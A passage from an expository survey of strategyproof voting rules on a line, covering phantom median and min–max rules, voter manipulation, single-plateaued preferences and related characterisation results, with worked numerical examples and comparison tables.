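Gaps weaken the protection against manipulation by groups. Disturbed min–max rules are still group strategyproof, but a group can sometimes change the outcome without leaving any member worse off, which is impossible when there are no gaps. With peaks 2, 5 and 9 and tie-break C, the outcome is 6. If the voter at 5 reports 4, the outcome changes to 4, which helps the voter at 2 and leaves the voter at 5 no worse off.

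### How far the preferences can widen

Allowing more preferences, unlike restricting them, may give voters new reasons to lie. In *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes*, Barberà, Massó and Neme (1999) find the largest set of preferences for which a given scheme remains strategyproof. They assume that the outcomes are whole numbers, that voters are never indifferent, and that any outcome may be a voter's favourite. They also extend the result to several dimensions.

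The answer depends on how much a voter's ballot limits the others. Suppose first that he can influence the result at every point of the scale. Then he must prefer each outcome that is still possible after he votes honestly to every outcome farther from his peak on the same side.

With four voters and phantoms at 3, 5 and 7, an honest vote by a voter with peak 4 can lead to any outcome from 3 to 7. His preference must be single-peaked on these outcomes, and he must prefer 3 to 0, 1 and 2, and 7 to 8, 9 and 10. He may rank 0, 1 and 2 in any order, even preferring 0 to 2, because an honest vote never leads to any of them. If the other three voters report 0, the outcome is 3. He could lower it to 0, 1 or 2, but he has no reason to, because he prefers 3 to all of them.

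The ordinary median of three or more voters can produce any outcome, so it is strategyproof only for single-peaked preferences. A dictatorship always selects the dictator's favourite, so it is strategyproof however the dictator ranks the other outcomes.

In 1995, Serizawa proposed a necessary condition that covers fewer of the outcomes a voter could reach by lying. Barberà and colleagues show that it is not sufficient. In their example, two voters choose from 1, 2, 3 and 4 with a phantom at 3. Voter 2 ranks the outcomes 4, 1, 2, 3, from best to worst, which Serizawa's condition permits because he prefers 4 to 3. If voter 1 reports 1 and voter 2 reports 4, the outcome is 3, voter 2's worst, but he can get 1 by reporting 1 instead.

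If a voter has no influence over part of the scale, his preferences can be even less restricted. In the two-voter rule with parameters 4 and 6, voter 2 influences the outcome from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, but can never move it from one stretch to the other. The condition therefore applies to each stretch separately. If voter 2's peak is 2, he must prefer 3 to 4, and 6 to anything higher, but he may prefer 6 to 3. When voter 1's peak is 3, for example, voter 2 can only choose between 3 and 4, so preferring 6 to 3 gives him no reason to lie.

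### When min–max rules are the only ones

A domain is the set of preferences that voters may hold. If the domain is too large, some min–max rules become manipulable, and if it is too small, rules other than min–max rules become strategyproof. In *On single-peaked domains and min-max rules*, Achuthankutty and Roy (2018) asked for which domains the unanimous strategyproof rules are exactly the unanimous min–max rules.

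The preferences must be single-peaked, but the domain does not need to contain every single-peaked preference. It is enough that for any two neighbouring outcomes, each voter may rank either one first and the other second. If the outcomes are whole numbers, for instance, some permitted preference must rank 5 first and 6 second, and another must rank 6 first and 5 second.

To see why this is necessary, suppose that voter 2 can have peak 5, but only with 4 as his second choice. Let the rule select voter 2's peak, except that it selects 4 when his peak is 5 and voter 1's peak is 4 or lower. In that case voter 2 gets his second choice, and no ballot would give him 5. Voter 1 can affect the outcome only when voter 2 reports 5, and he then gets whichever of 4 and 5 he prefers. The rule is unanimous and strategyproof, but it is not a min–max rule. With voter 1 at 4, moving voter 2's ballot from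 5 to 6 changes the outcome from 4 to 6, whereas a min–max rule would leave it at 4 because both ballots are above 4. If voter 2 could rank 6 second when his peak is 5, he would gain by reporting 6.

With two voters, we can prove by contradiction that the condition is sufficient. Fix voter 1's preference and suppose that voter 2 can reach a and b but none of the one or more outcomes between them. Voter 2 can reach voter 1's peak by reporting the same peak, so that peak is not in the gap. Suppose it is at or below a, and that voter 2 ranks b−1 first and b second. Voter 2 can't reach b−1, so he gets b. But if voter 1 reported b−1 as his peak, unanimity would make b−1 the outcome, which voter 1 prefers to b. This contradicts strategyproofness, and the mirror-image argument covers a peak at or above b.

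The outcomes voter 2 can reach therefore have no gaps, and his best choice among them depends only on his peak. The same is true of voter 1, so the rule is tops-only and, by the earlier proof, a min–max rule.

#### Two rules that identify the domain

Two rules are enough to test whether preferences on a line are single-peaked, provided that every outcome is the favourite in some permitted preference. One rule picks the largest reported peak and the other picks the smallest, and the test is whether both are strategyproof. For example, if a voter with peak 2 prefers 8 to 5 and everyone else reports 5, the largest-peak rule picks 5 when he reports truthfully, but he can get 8 by reporting 8. Any failure of single-peakedness above a voter's peak lets him manipulate the largest-peak rule in this way, and any failure below it lets him manipulate the smallest-peak rule.

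*A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* (Bhattacharya and Pramanik, 2026) extends this test to trees, which are networks without loops. An example is a set of villages along three roads that meet at a junction. A preference is single-peaked on a tree if, whenever one point lies on the path from the voter's peak to a second point, the voter prefers the first point to the second. Each end of the tree has its own extreme rule, which selects the point nearest to that end from the paths between the reported peaks. If the reported peaks are at the ends of the first two roads, the extreme rule for the third road selects the junction, even though it is nobody's peak.

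Their theorem says that all the extreme rules on a tree are strategyproof exactly when all permitted preferences are single-peaked on that tree. To see why single-peakedness is enough, let z be the point that an extreme rule would select from the peaks of all voters but one. Whatever the remaining voter reports, the outcome is on the path from z to the rule's end of the tree. An honest report gives him the point on this path nearest to his peak. The route from his peak to any other point on the path goes through that nearest point, so he likes the nearest point best.

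### What voters can gain when preferences are not single-peaked

A designer may expect voters to have single-peaked preferences but not be sure that they do. If voters may have any preference with a unique favourite, every phantom median rule that isn't constant becomes manipulable, but the rules differ in which voters can gain by manipulating and how much those voters need to know.

Arribillaga and Massó compare rules by the preferences that could give a voter a reason to lie. One rule is at least as manipulable as another if every preference that lets a voter gain by lying under the second rule, for some ballots of the others, also lets him gain by lying under the first.

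For phantom median rules, the comparison depends on four of the n+1 phantoms. A rule with phantoms y₁ ≤ … ≤ yₙ₊₁ is at least as manipulable as one with phantoms x₁ ≤ … ≤ xₙ₊₁, where neither is constant, exactly when

[x₁, xₙ₊₁] ⊆ [y₁, yₙ₊₁] and [x₂, xₙ] ⊆ [y₂, yₙ].

Wider intervals leave more outcomes possible after a voter votes, and he has no reason to lie only if his preference is single-peaked over all of them. In a unanimous rule, the lowest and highest phantoms are at the ends of the scale, so only the second interval matters, which runs from the lowest to the highest of the remaining n−1 phantoms.

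By this measure, the ordinary median is among the most manipulable rules, since its n−1 phantoms are split between the two ends of the scale. The least manipulable unanimous rules have all n−1 phantoms at one point. For example, with five voters and four phantoms at 5, the outcome is 5 unless all the peaks are on the same side of 5.

A phantom median rule can be inefficient when preferences are unrestricted. Suppose the peaks are 2, 2, 2, 9 and 9, the rule selects 5, and the voters at 9 rank 2 second. Everyone then prefers 2 to 5. Arribillaga and Massó show that, without single-peakedness, a phantom median rule is efficient only if all its phantoms are at the ends. Among these efficient rules, the smallest-peak and largest-peak rules are the least manipulable.

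#### Obvious manipulations

A voter who could gain by lying may not know it, because the gain may depend on ballots he hasn't seen. Troyan and Morrill (2020) call a profitable lie obvious if its best possible outcome is better than an honest report's best, or its worst is better than an honest report's worst. A voter can check this without knowing how anyone else will vote.

Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2022), in *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules*, apply this test to rules on a finite scale, where preferences must be strict but are otherwise unrestricted. They show that a tops-only rule that can select every outcome has no obvious manipulations exactly when any voter who can rule out an outcome with one ballot also rules it out with every ballot that doesn't name it as his favourite.

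This means that a unanimous phantom median rule on the whole numbers from 0 to 10 must have the lowest of its n−1 phantoms at 0 or 1 and the highest at 9 or 10. If the lowest phantom is 1, 0 wins only when every voter reports 0, so any voter with another favourite vetoes it by reporting honestly.

If the lowest phantom is 3, however, a voter can do better by lying. For example, with five voters and phantoms at 3, 5, 5 and 7, one voter may have peak 0 and consider 2 the worst outcome. If he reports 0 and the others all report 2, the outcome is 2. If he reports 3, the outcome is at least 3 whatever the others report, so lying improves his worst case.

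If a min–max rule is unanimous and not dictatorial, then for every voter i, the parameter of the group of all other voters must be 0 or 1, and the parameter of i alone must be 9 or 10.

#### Groups

*Obvious group manipulations in voting*, from November 2026, extends the test to groups that coordinate their ballots. A joint lie is obvious if it satisfies either of two conditions:

- Honest ballots could lead to an outcome that every member likes less than anything the lie could lead to.
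- The lie could lead to an outcome that every member likes better than anything honest ballots could lead to.

With three or more outcomes, the only tops-only rules that can select every outcome and resist groups of all sizes are dictatorships. Other rules can still resist small groups. For a unanimous phantom median rule on the scale from 0 to 10, let L be the number of its n−1 phantoms at 0 or 1, H the number at 9 or 10, and E the number at exactly 0 or 10. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* proves that the largest group size up to which the rule has no obvious manipulations is

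min{L, H, E+1}.

The last term matters for groups whose members disagree. Suppose five voters use phantoms at 1, 1, 9 and 9. Two of the voters have peaks at 0 and 10, and each ranks the other's peak second. If both vote honestly, the outcome must be between 1 and 9. If both report 0, the outcome can be 0, which both prefer to anything from 1 to 9.

When there are at least four outcomes, the best phantom median rules resist groups of any size below n/2. With three outcomes, the limit is 2n/3, because a phantom at the middle outcome counts towards both L and H.

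The corresponding conditions for unanimous, non-dictatorial min–max rules apply to every group C of up to k voters, where k is less than n. The parameter of the group of voters outside C must be 0 or 1, and the parameter of C must be 9 or 10. Also, for every way of dividing C into two non-empty parts A and B, either the parameter of the group of voters outside B is 0 or the parameter of A is 10.

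#### Safe manipulations

A cautious voter might lie only if the lie is safe, meaning that, given the ballots he knows, it never leads to a worse outcome than honesty and sometimes leads to a better one. Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, calculates how many other ballots the voter must see before a safe lie is possible.

Suppose a unanimous phantom median rule has ℓ of its n−1 phantoms at the bottom of the scale and r at the top. The smallest number of known ballots that can make a safe lie possible is

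1 + min{ℓ, r}.

If a voter knows fewer of the ballots, any lie is risky, because the unknown ballots could be ones where he would get his favourite by voting honestly but not by lying.

If all the phantoms are at 5, knowing one other ballot can be enough for a voter to have a lie that might help him and cannot hurt him. Suppose one of five voters ranks 2 first, then 8, 7 and 6 in that order, with 5 somewhere lower, and knows that another voter will report 10. If he votes honestly, the outcome will be 5. If he reports 8, the outcome will still be 5 unless everyone else is above 5, in which case it will be 6, 7 or 8.

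The table compares rules for five voters on the whole numbers from 0 to 10.

| Phantoms | Interval in the manipulability comparison | Largest group size resisted | Known ballots needed for a safe lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 (the median) | 0 to 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 9, 10 | 0 to 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 5, 5, 10 | 0 to 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 9, 9 | 1 to 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 5, 5, 7 | 3 to 7 | 0 | 1 |
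| 5, 5, 5, 5 | Only 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 (the smallest peak) | Only 0 | 0 | 1 |

A zero in the third column means that even a single voter has an obvious manipulation.

The median does worst in the comparison by preferences and best in the other two. It leaves every outcome possible after a voter has voted, so many kinds of preference can give him a reason to lie. But this also makes it hard for him to tell whether a lie will help. Yoshimura proves that, when the number of voters is odd, the median is the only unanimous phantom median rule that requires as many as (n+1)/2 known ballots. No anonymous, unanimous, tops-only rule can require more if the winner always still wins when a voter switches his ballot to it.

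Ranking rules by the number of profiles at which someone can gain also favours rules that are easy to manipulate safely. Yoshimura cites a result by Maus and colleagues (2007) about the rule that keeps a fixed status quo unless all voters name the same alternative. When there are at least three alternatives and more voters than alternatives, no anonymous tops-only rule that can select every alternative has fewer manipulable profiles than this one. On a scale with three outcomes and the status quo in the middle, it is the rule with every phantom at the middle outcome. Yet a voter may need to know only one other ballot to lie safely. If he knows that someone else will vote for his second choice, his own favourite can no longer win, so he loses nothing by voting for the second choice too.

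## Voters with several favourites

A voter's preference is single-plateaued if his favourite outcomes form an interval, called his plateau, and outcomes get strictly worse as one moves away from it on either side. For example, a committee member may be equally happy with any budget from 3 to 6 and like other amounts less. A single-peaked preference has a plateau of one point, while a voter who does not care about the outcome has the whole scale as his plateau.

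A min–max rule takes one number from each voter, but a voter with a plateau has many favourites. Suppose three voters use the median, two of them have peaks at 2 and 9, and the third has the plateau [3, 6]. The outcome is 3 if the third voter reports 3, and 6 if he reports 6. He likes both equally, but the voter at 2 prefers 3 and the voter at 9 prefers 6. The third voter can therefore change the outcome without making himself worse off, which no voter can do under a min–max rule when everyone has a single peak.

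### Counting the left end

A simple fix is to have voters report their plateaus and take the median of the left ends. This rule is strategyproof because, with the other ballots fixed, the outcomes a voter can reach form an interval [α, β], and an honest ballot gives him the point in that interval nearest to the left end of his plateau.

- If his left end is in the interval, he gets it, and it is one of his favourites.
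- If his left end is below α, he gets α. Either α is on his plateau, or it is above the plateau and everything else he can reach is even higher.
- If his left end is above β, his whole plateau is above β, so β is the best he can reach.

The argument requires only that the left end is a favourite, so it also holds for the right end, the midpoint or any other point of the plateau, provided the choice depends only on the voter's own ballot. It also holds for any min–max rule in place of the median.

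However, the left-end rule can be inefficient. With plateaus [0, 10], [0, 10] and [5, 6], the left ends are 0, 0 and 5, so the rule selects 0, although 5 is a favourite of all three voters. The right ends are 10, 10 and 6, so using them selects 10, which is also inefficient. Midpoints give 5 here, but they still give 5 if the third voter's only favourite is 9, which the other two voters like equally well. Two voters who are indifferent over the whole scale fix the median at whichever point represents it, and the third voter cannot move it.

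Some other min–max rules avoid this problem. A rule that chooses the smallest right end gives 6 for the three plateaus, which is a favourite of every voter. This rule is efficient in general, because a higher outcome would be worse for the voter whose right end was chosen, and a lower one would be better for nobody, since no plateau lies entirely below the smallest right end. Choosing the largest left end is efficient by the same argument with the directions reversed.

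The median of three is efficient only if the point that represents an indifferent voter depends on the other ballots. Suppose each voter either has a single peak or is indifferent between all outcomes, and the rule places indifferent voters at the lowest peak among the others. With peaks 2 and 9 and one indifferent voter, the outcome is the median of 2, 9 and 2, which is 2. With one peak and two indifferent voters, the outcome is that peak. The rule is strategyproof because it selects the lower median of the voters who have a peak, and a voter with a peak never gains by claiming to be indifferent.

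Some ways of using the other ballots to place an indifferent voter let others gain by misreporting. If the rule counted the indifferent voter at the midpoint between the other two peaks, the outcome for peaks 2 and 9 would be 5.5, and the voter at 2 could lower it to 4.5 by reporting 0.

### Berga's two stages

Berga (1998), in *Strategy-proofness and single-plateaued preferences*, showed that every strategyproof rule for plateaus on a closed interval works in two stages. The designer chooses a tie-break, which picks one point from each voter's plateau, and a min–max rule, which computes the outcome from those points. The tie-break may use the other voters' ballots, as long as it gives those voters no reason to lie.

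De, Panda and Pramanik (2026) point out in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference* that the theorem assumes a version of tops-only. Since voters no longer have a single top, the condition becomes plateau-only, which means the outcome may depend on each voter's plateau but not on how he ranks the outcomes outside it.

For a strategyproof rule, plateau-only implies that the range has no gaps. If the rule can select x, it also selects x when every voter has a single peak at x, by the argument used to prove that onto rules are unanimous. The rule therefore has the same range when restricted to voters with single peaks. For these voters, plateau-only means tops-only, so by Moulin's theorem the restricted rule is a min–max rule and its range is a closed interval.

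We can extend this to other profiles by replacing plateaus with peaks one at a time. Suppose the outcome is x.

- If x is on a voter's plateau, replace the plateau with a peak at x. The outcome stays at x, since the voter could otherwise get x by reporting the plateau.
- If the plateau lies above x, replace it with a peak at its left end. The outcome cannot fall, because a voter with this peak would then report the plateau to get x back. It cannot rise either. Some voters with the original plateau prefer everything above it to everything below it, and they would gain by reporting the peak.
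- If the plateau lies below x, the same argument works with its right end.

The outcome is still x when every voter has a single peak, so x is the min–max outcome when each plateau is represented by its point nearest to x.

This argument also gives the range of outcomes the min–max rule allows for a given set of plateaus. The outcome is lowest when every representative is the left end of its plateau and highest when every representative is the right end. Sliding the representatives from left to right moves the outcome continuously, so every outcome in between is also possible. For the median and the plateaus [0, 10], [0, 10] and [5, 6], the tie-break can therefore select any point on the scale, from 0 to 10.

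#### How many numbers the tie-break needs

Moulin's formula describes a rule by a fixed list of numbers. With Berga's description, the designer still has to find a strategyproof tie-break. A small example shows how much work this takes. Suppose there are two voters and a phantom at 5, so the outcome for peaks p₁ and p₂ is the median of p₁, p₂ and 5. The only plateau allowed is the whole scale.

If voter 1 is indifferent and voter 2 has peak p, the outcome can be

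med{p, α, β}

for any α from 0 to 5 and any β from 5 to 10. With α = β = 5, the outcome is always 5. With α = 0 and β = 10, voter 2 gets his peak, as efficiency requires. The designer can choose a different pair for the case where voter 2 is the indifferent one. He also needs a default outcome for the case where both are indifferent, and it must lie in both intervals, since otherwise a voter could gain by claiming to be indifferent.

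The designer must now choose six numbers instead of one phantom. If voters can have any plateau, the designer must make such choices for infinitely many plateaus, and the choice for one voter's plateau can depend on another's. Lederer (2025), in *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain*, writes that an appealing closed-form characterisation of strategyproof rules has yet to be found for such preferences.

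*A note on strategy-proofness and single-plateaued preferences* (Berga, 2025) gives a recursive procedure that builds strategyproof, plateau-only rules by adding voters one at a time. The procedure uses Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires a choice to stay the same when only unchosen options are removed. For a single voter, this would mean that a rule picking 3 from the plateau [0, 10] must also pick 3 from [2, 8]. Strategyproofness alone allows the rule to pick any point of [2, 8].

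### Where Moulin's proof breaks

Most of Moulin's proof still works for plateau-only rules. An honest voter gets one of the best outcomes in his option set, and this set is a closed interval, for the same reasons as with single peaks.

When voters can have several favourites, the proof fails at the step that derives the one-voter formula, min{β, max{p, α}}. A voter with a single peak has one best outcome in [α, β]. A voter whose plateau overlaps the interval in more than one point has several, and strategyproofness does not determine which of them he gets. The rest of the proof reuses the formula to find how α and β depend on the other ballots, so each additional voter adds more undetermined choices.

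When voters can have several favourites, a strategyproof rule that is onto need not be tops-only either. De and colleagues give an example in which each voter either has a single peak or is completely indifferent between the outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10. If voter 1 has a peak, it wins. If he is indifferent, 0 wins if voter 2 prefers it to 10, and otherwise 10 wins. This rule is strategyproof and can select every outcome, but it is not tops-only. If voter 2 has peak 5 and everyone else is indifferent, his peak alone does not determine whether 0 or 10 wins. In both cases, 5 would be better for him and just as good for the others.

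With single peaks, such a gap in voter 2's option set would give voter 1 a reason to misreport. If voter 1 is completely indifferent, they gain nothing by misreporting, so the gap can occur.

De and colleagues prove that a strategyproof rule on this domain must be tops-only if it is also efficient. Once we fix which voters are indifferent, the remaining voters face an efficient and strategyproof rule for single-peaked preferences, and Weymark showed that such rules are tops-only.

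Ties at the bottom of a preference also make efficiency more demanding. Cantala (2004) studied voters with an outside option, who rank all outcomes outside an acceptable interval equally last. Suppose two such voters have peaks 2 and 9, and neither finds 5 acceptable. A phantom at 5 makes 5 the outcome, although 2 would be better for one voter and no worse for the other. Berga and Moreno report Cantala's result that the only efficient and strategyproof rules for these preferences are the min–max rules that always select some voter's peak.

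### Changing the outcome at no cost

The voter with plateau [3, 6] can change the outcome without changing his own welfare, so the median is no longer non-bossy. The term comes from the study of private goods, where a bossy person can change what others receive without changing his own share. Every committee rule is non-bossy in that original sense, because everyone receives the same outcome.

With single peaks, the strategyproof rules without gaps are non-bossy because they are min–max rules. Berga and Moreno prove by contradiction that, conversely, a strategyproof and non-bossy rule has no gaps. Suppose the rule can select 4 and 6 but nothing between them. We start from a profile where 4 wins and switch the voters one at a time to a preference with peak 5 that ranks 4 and 6 equally. After each switch the outcome must be 4 or 6, because these are the voter's best outcomes in the range and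 he could get 4 with his old ballot. If the outcome became 6, he could change it back to 4 without affecting his welfare, and the rule would be bossy. So 4 still wins when everyone has the new preference. But if we start from a profile where 6 wins, the same argument shows that 6 wins at the same final profile, which is a contradiction.

When preferences can have plateaus, only constant rules are non-bossy. A completely indifferent voter has the same welfare whatever he reports, so under a non-bossy rule none of his ballots can change the outcome. A voter who isn't indifferent can cast the same ballots, so he can't change it either. This holds for every voter, so the outcome is always the same. The argument doesn't use strategyproofness, and it also excludes dictatorships, because an indifferent dictator can still decide what everyone else gets.

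Barberà (2007), in *Indifferences and Domain Restrictions*, warned that allowing indifference can preserve a result, improve it or destroy it. Allowing plateaus preserves the median's strategyproofness when the median is taken over their left ends, but makes non-bossiness impossible for any rule whose outcome depends on voters' preferences.

The loss matters even if no voter acts against his own interest. Suppose voters report plateaus, the outcome is the median of the left ends, and two voters have single peaks at 2 and 9. A third voter with plateau [3, 6] gets 3 by reporting honestly and 5 by reporting [5, 6]. Both ballots give him one of his best reachable outcomes whatever the others do, but they lead to different outcomes. Using a result by Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, Berga and Moreno conclude that only a constant rule can guarantee the intended outcome under direct reporting for all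 such optimal ballots. With single peaks, every min–max rule gives this guarantee.

### Plateau-invariance and Maskin monotonicity

Maskin monotonicity is a related condition from implementation theory, which studies which outcomes a designer can bring about through a game. Suppose x wins and a voter then changes his preference. If every alternative he ranked no higher than x before is still ranked no higher than x, then x must still win.

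When preferences can have plateaus, only a constant rule can satisfy this condition. Suppose 3 wins at one profile and 7 at another, and every voter's preference then changes to one with the plateau [3, 7]. Both outcomes are now among every voter's favourites, so neither has fallen in anyone's ranking. The condition therefore requires 3 to win at the new profile if we started from the first profile, and 7 to win there if we started from the second.

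Berga and Moreno weaken the condition in two ways. Weak Maskin monotonicity requires x to keep winning only if everything strictly worse than x for the voter stays strictly worse, and everything tied with x becomes no better than x. Widening a peak at 3 to the plateau [3, 7] fails this test, because 7 was worse than 3 and is now tied with it.

Plateau-invariance takes a different approach and considers only outcomes that are among a voter's favourites. If his plateau is more than a single point, the outcome must stay the same when he changes his ballot in either of these ways:

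- The outcome was in the interior of his old plateau and is still on the new one.
- The outcome was at one end of his old plateau and is at the same end of the new one.

For single-peaked ballots, plateau-invariance requires only that an outcome at a voter's peak stay the same when the voter changes their ballot but keeps the same peak. Strategyproofness already implies this. Plateau-invariance is part of a stronger condition that Moulin introduced in 1984 for his generalised Condorcet winners.

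The left-end median is plateau-invariant. After either change, the voter's left end is still at the outcome, or it started below the outcome and has not passed it, so the median doesn't move. Since the left-end median can be inefficient, plateau-invariance doesn't guarantee efficiency.

The table shows which strategyproof rules satisfy each condition. A rule is weakly non-bossy if no voter can change the outcome by switching between two ballots that both rank the old and new outcomes equally.

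| Condition | Single peaks | Plateaus |
|---|---|---|
| Non-bossiness | The min–max rules | Only constant rules |
| Maskin monotonicity | The weakly non-bossy rules | Only constant rules |
| Weak Maskin monotonicity | The weakly non-bossy rules | The weakly non-bossy rules |
| Plateau-invariance | All strategyproof rules | Some of the weakly non-bossy rules without gaps |

The left-end median is weakly non-bossy. A voter who changes his ballot from [3, 6] to [5, 6] can move the outcome from 3 to 5, but this does not violate the condition because the new ballot ranks 5 above 3. A majority vote between 0 and 10 is not weakly non-bossy if it breaks ties using the peaks of the indifferent voters. An indifferent voter can then change the outcome by reporting a different peak while still ranking 0 and 10 equally.

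Strategyproof and weakly non-bossy rules satisfy weak Maskin monotonicity. Suppose that a change of ballot meets the monotonicity test but moves the outcome from x to y. By strategyproofness, the old ballot ranks x at least as high as y, and the new one ranks y at least as high as x. If the old ballot ranked x strictly higher, then by the test the new one would too, which is a contradiction. So the old ballot ranks them equally. By the test, the new ballot then ranks y no higher than x, so it also ranks them equally. But under a weakly non-bossy rule, the outcome cannot change from x to y if both ballots rank them equally.

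#### Why plateau-invariance rules out gaps

Weak non-bossiness allows gaps in the range. For example, if voter 1 alone chooses between 0 and 10, and 0 wins when he likes them equally, the rule is strategyproof and weakly non-bossy.

If a strategyproof rule is also plateau-invariant, its range has no gaps. The argument is similar to the one for non-bossy rules. Suppose the rule can select 4 and 6 but nothing between them. We start from a profile where 4 wins and give the first voter the plateau [4, 5]. Outcome 4 is his only favourite in the range and he could get it with his old ballot, so 4 still wins. We then widen his plateau to [4, 6]. Outcome 4 is at the left end of both plateaus, so it still wins by plateau-invariance. After we repeat this for every voter, they all have the plateau [4, 6] and 4 wins. If we instead start from a profile where 6 wins and use [5, 6] as the intermediate plateau,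 we reach the same final profile with 6 winning, which is a contradiction.

The converse is false, because a strategyproof rule without gaps can violate plateau-invariance. In one of Berga and Moreno's examples, rescaled here, the rule selects 5 if 5 is on every plateau and otherwise selects the largest left end. With plateaus [3, 7], [3, 7] and [3, 4], the outcome is 3. If the third voter reports [3, 7] instead, 5 is on every plateau and becomes the outcome, even though 3 is the left end of both that voter's ballots.

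Berga and Moreno do not give a closed characterisation for single-plateaued preferences, but they suggest that plateau-invariance might make one possible, as the tops-only property did for single-peaked preferences.

### Favours between voters

The rule that counts indifferent voters at the lowest peak is strategyproof, but it lets an indifferent voter help someone else by misreporting. Suppose two voters have peaks at 2 and 9, and a third is indifferent. If the third voter reports truthfully, the outcome is 2. If he reports a peak at 9, the outcome is 9, which is better for the voter at 9 and no worse for the indifferent voter.

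De and colleagues call a rule pairwise strategyproof if no voter or pair of voters can misreport so that at least one of them gains and neither loses. They prove that, for three or more voters who each have a single peak or are completely indifferent, a rule is onto and pairwise strategyproof exactly when it is a target rule with a default. Such a rule selects its default if every voter is indifferent. Otherwise, it ignores the indifferent voters and selects a fixed target if the target lies between the lowest and highest peaks, or the peak nearest the target if it does not.

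To see why there is only one target, suppose one voter has peak 0 and another has peak 10. If a third voter is indifferent, every ballot he could cast must give the same outcome, because a ballot that lowered it would help the voter at 0 and one that raised it would help the voter at 10. We can get from any division of the voters between 0 and 10 to any other by changing one ballot at a time, always keeping someone at each end, so all these divisions have the same outcome. For an anonymous rule, these outcomes are the n−1 phantoms, so the phantoms must all be at the target.

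With only two voters, there is no third voter to help, so other rules also qualify. For example, a rule can choose voter 1's peak whenever he has one, and voter 2's peak when voter 1 is indifferent.

The theorem also requires the condition to rule out joint lies that help one voter and leave the other no worse off. If the condition ruled out only joint lies from which both voters gain, it would allow the rule under which voter 2 chooses between 0 and 10 whenever voter 1 is indifferent.

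Protection against favours makes the rule unresponsive to how many voters are at each point. With a target of 5, the outcome is 5 whether ninety-nine voters are at 9 and one is at 2, or one is at 9 and ninety-nine are at 2.

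## Selecting one outcome from reported intervals

In some votes, each person reports an interval and a rule selects one outcome. Lederer gives the example of choosing a start time for a group dinner, where people may find it easier to name a range that suits them than a single best minute. One rule for such votes, the left-end median, is strategyproof, but it ignores the right ends of the intervals and can miss an outcome that is everyone's favourite. Moulin in 1984 and Lederer in 2025 described rules that use both ends.

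### Majority votes with fixed ballots

When voters have single-peaked preferences, the generalised Condorcet winners studied in Moulin's *Generalized Condorcet-winners for single peaked and single-plateau preferences* (1984) are the outcomes chosen by the efficient phantom median rules. The n peaks and n−1 fixed ballots make an odd number of votes, so their median defeats every other outcome in a majority vote that includes the fixed ballots.

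The 1984 paper characterises these rules without using strategyproofness. It asks how the choice should respond when some outcomes become unavailable, and uses two conditions, both known as independence of irrelevant alternatives:

- Nash's version requires the rule to keep selecting x if x remains available after other outcomes are removed.
- Arrow's version requires the choice to depend only on how voters rank the available outcomes.

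A rule that selects the midpoint of the two middle peaks cannot satisfy both Nash's condition and Arrow's. With peaks 2, 3, 7 and 9, the midpoint is 5. If the second voter's peak were 5 instead of 3, it would be 6. If everything below 5 then becomes unavailable, Nash's condition requires the rule to still select 5 in the first case and 6 in the second. But Arrow's condition requires the same choice in both cases, because a voter with peak 3 and one with peak 5 rank the remaining outcomes identically, from lowest to highest.

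A phantom median rule satisfies both conditions. Removing all outcomes below 5 raises all lower ballots to 5, including the fixed ones, and this changes the median only if the median was below 5. A dictatorship that picks one fixed voter's favourite available outcome also satisfies both, so the conditions do not imply anonymity.

Moulin extended the characterisation to single-plateaued preferences and showed that no larger set of preferences is compatible with both conditions. Lederer describes the rules for these preferences as roughly a median of the plateaus' endpoints and some additional parameters.

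The endpoints determine which outcomes survive a majority vote. An outcome x survives every lower proposal if the voters whose plateaus lie entirely below x do not outnumber those whose plateaus start at x or above, or equivalently, if at most half of all the endpoints lie below x. Likewise, x survives every higher proposal if at most half of the endpoints lie above it. The undefeated outcomes are therefore those between the two middle endpoints, where each fixed ballot counts as a plateau with both ends at the same point.

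For the plateaus [0, 10], [0, 10] and [5, 6], with fixed ballots at 0 and 10, the endpoints are 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 6, 10, 10, 10 and 10. Every outcome from 5 to 6 is undefeated, so selecting one outcome still requires a choice among them.

### Position-threshold rules

Lederer's position-threshold rules work on a finite scale. They resemble a yes-or-no vote at each outcome k on whether the result should be at most k, except that some voters can cast a fraction of a yes vote. The number that each voter contributes is his position at k. For a voter who reports the interval [l, r], it is

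- 1 if r ≤ k, so that his whole interval is at or below k,
- 0 if k < l, so that his whole interval is above k,
- α_k if l ≤ k < r, so that his interval extends from k or below to above k.

For each outcome k, the designer chooses a weight α_k from 0 to 1 and a threshold θ_k strictly between 0 and 1. The thresholds never increase with k. The rule averages the voters' positions at each outcome and selects the lowest outcome whose average is at least its threshold. At the highest outcome, every voter's position is 1, so some outcome always qualifies.

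Suppose three voters choose from the outcomes 1 to 5 and report [1, 4], [2, 5] and 3 alone. The table shows their positions when every outcome has the same weight α, and then the averages for three values of α.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter with [1, 4] | α | α | α | 1 | 1 |
| Voter with [2, 5] | 0 | α | α | α | 1 |
| Voter with 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average if α = 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
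| Average if α = 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Average if α = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

If every threshold is 1/2, the rule selects the median of the left ends, 2, when α = 1 and the median of the right ends, 4, when α = 0. When α = 1/2, it selects 3, but raising the thresholds to 3/4 changes this outcome to 4.

#### Weights that vary along the scale

The weights also describe how to split an interval into ballots for single outcomes. An interval [l, r] with more than one outcome counts as α_l of a ballot at l, α_k − α_{k−1} at each outcome k strictly between the ends, and the remaining 1 − α_{r−1} at r. Suppose the weights at outcomes 1 to 4 are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The interval [1, 2] then counts as 0.8 of a ballot at 2, and [4, 5] counts as 0.8 of a ballot at 4, so this rule gives more weight to the end of an interval nearer the middle of the scale.

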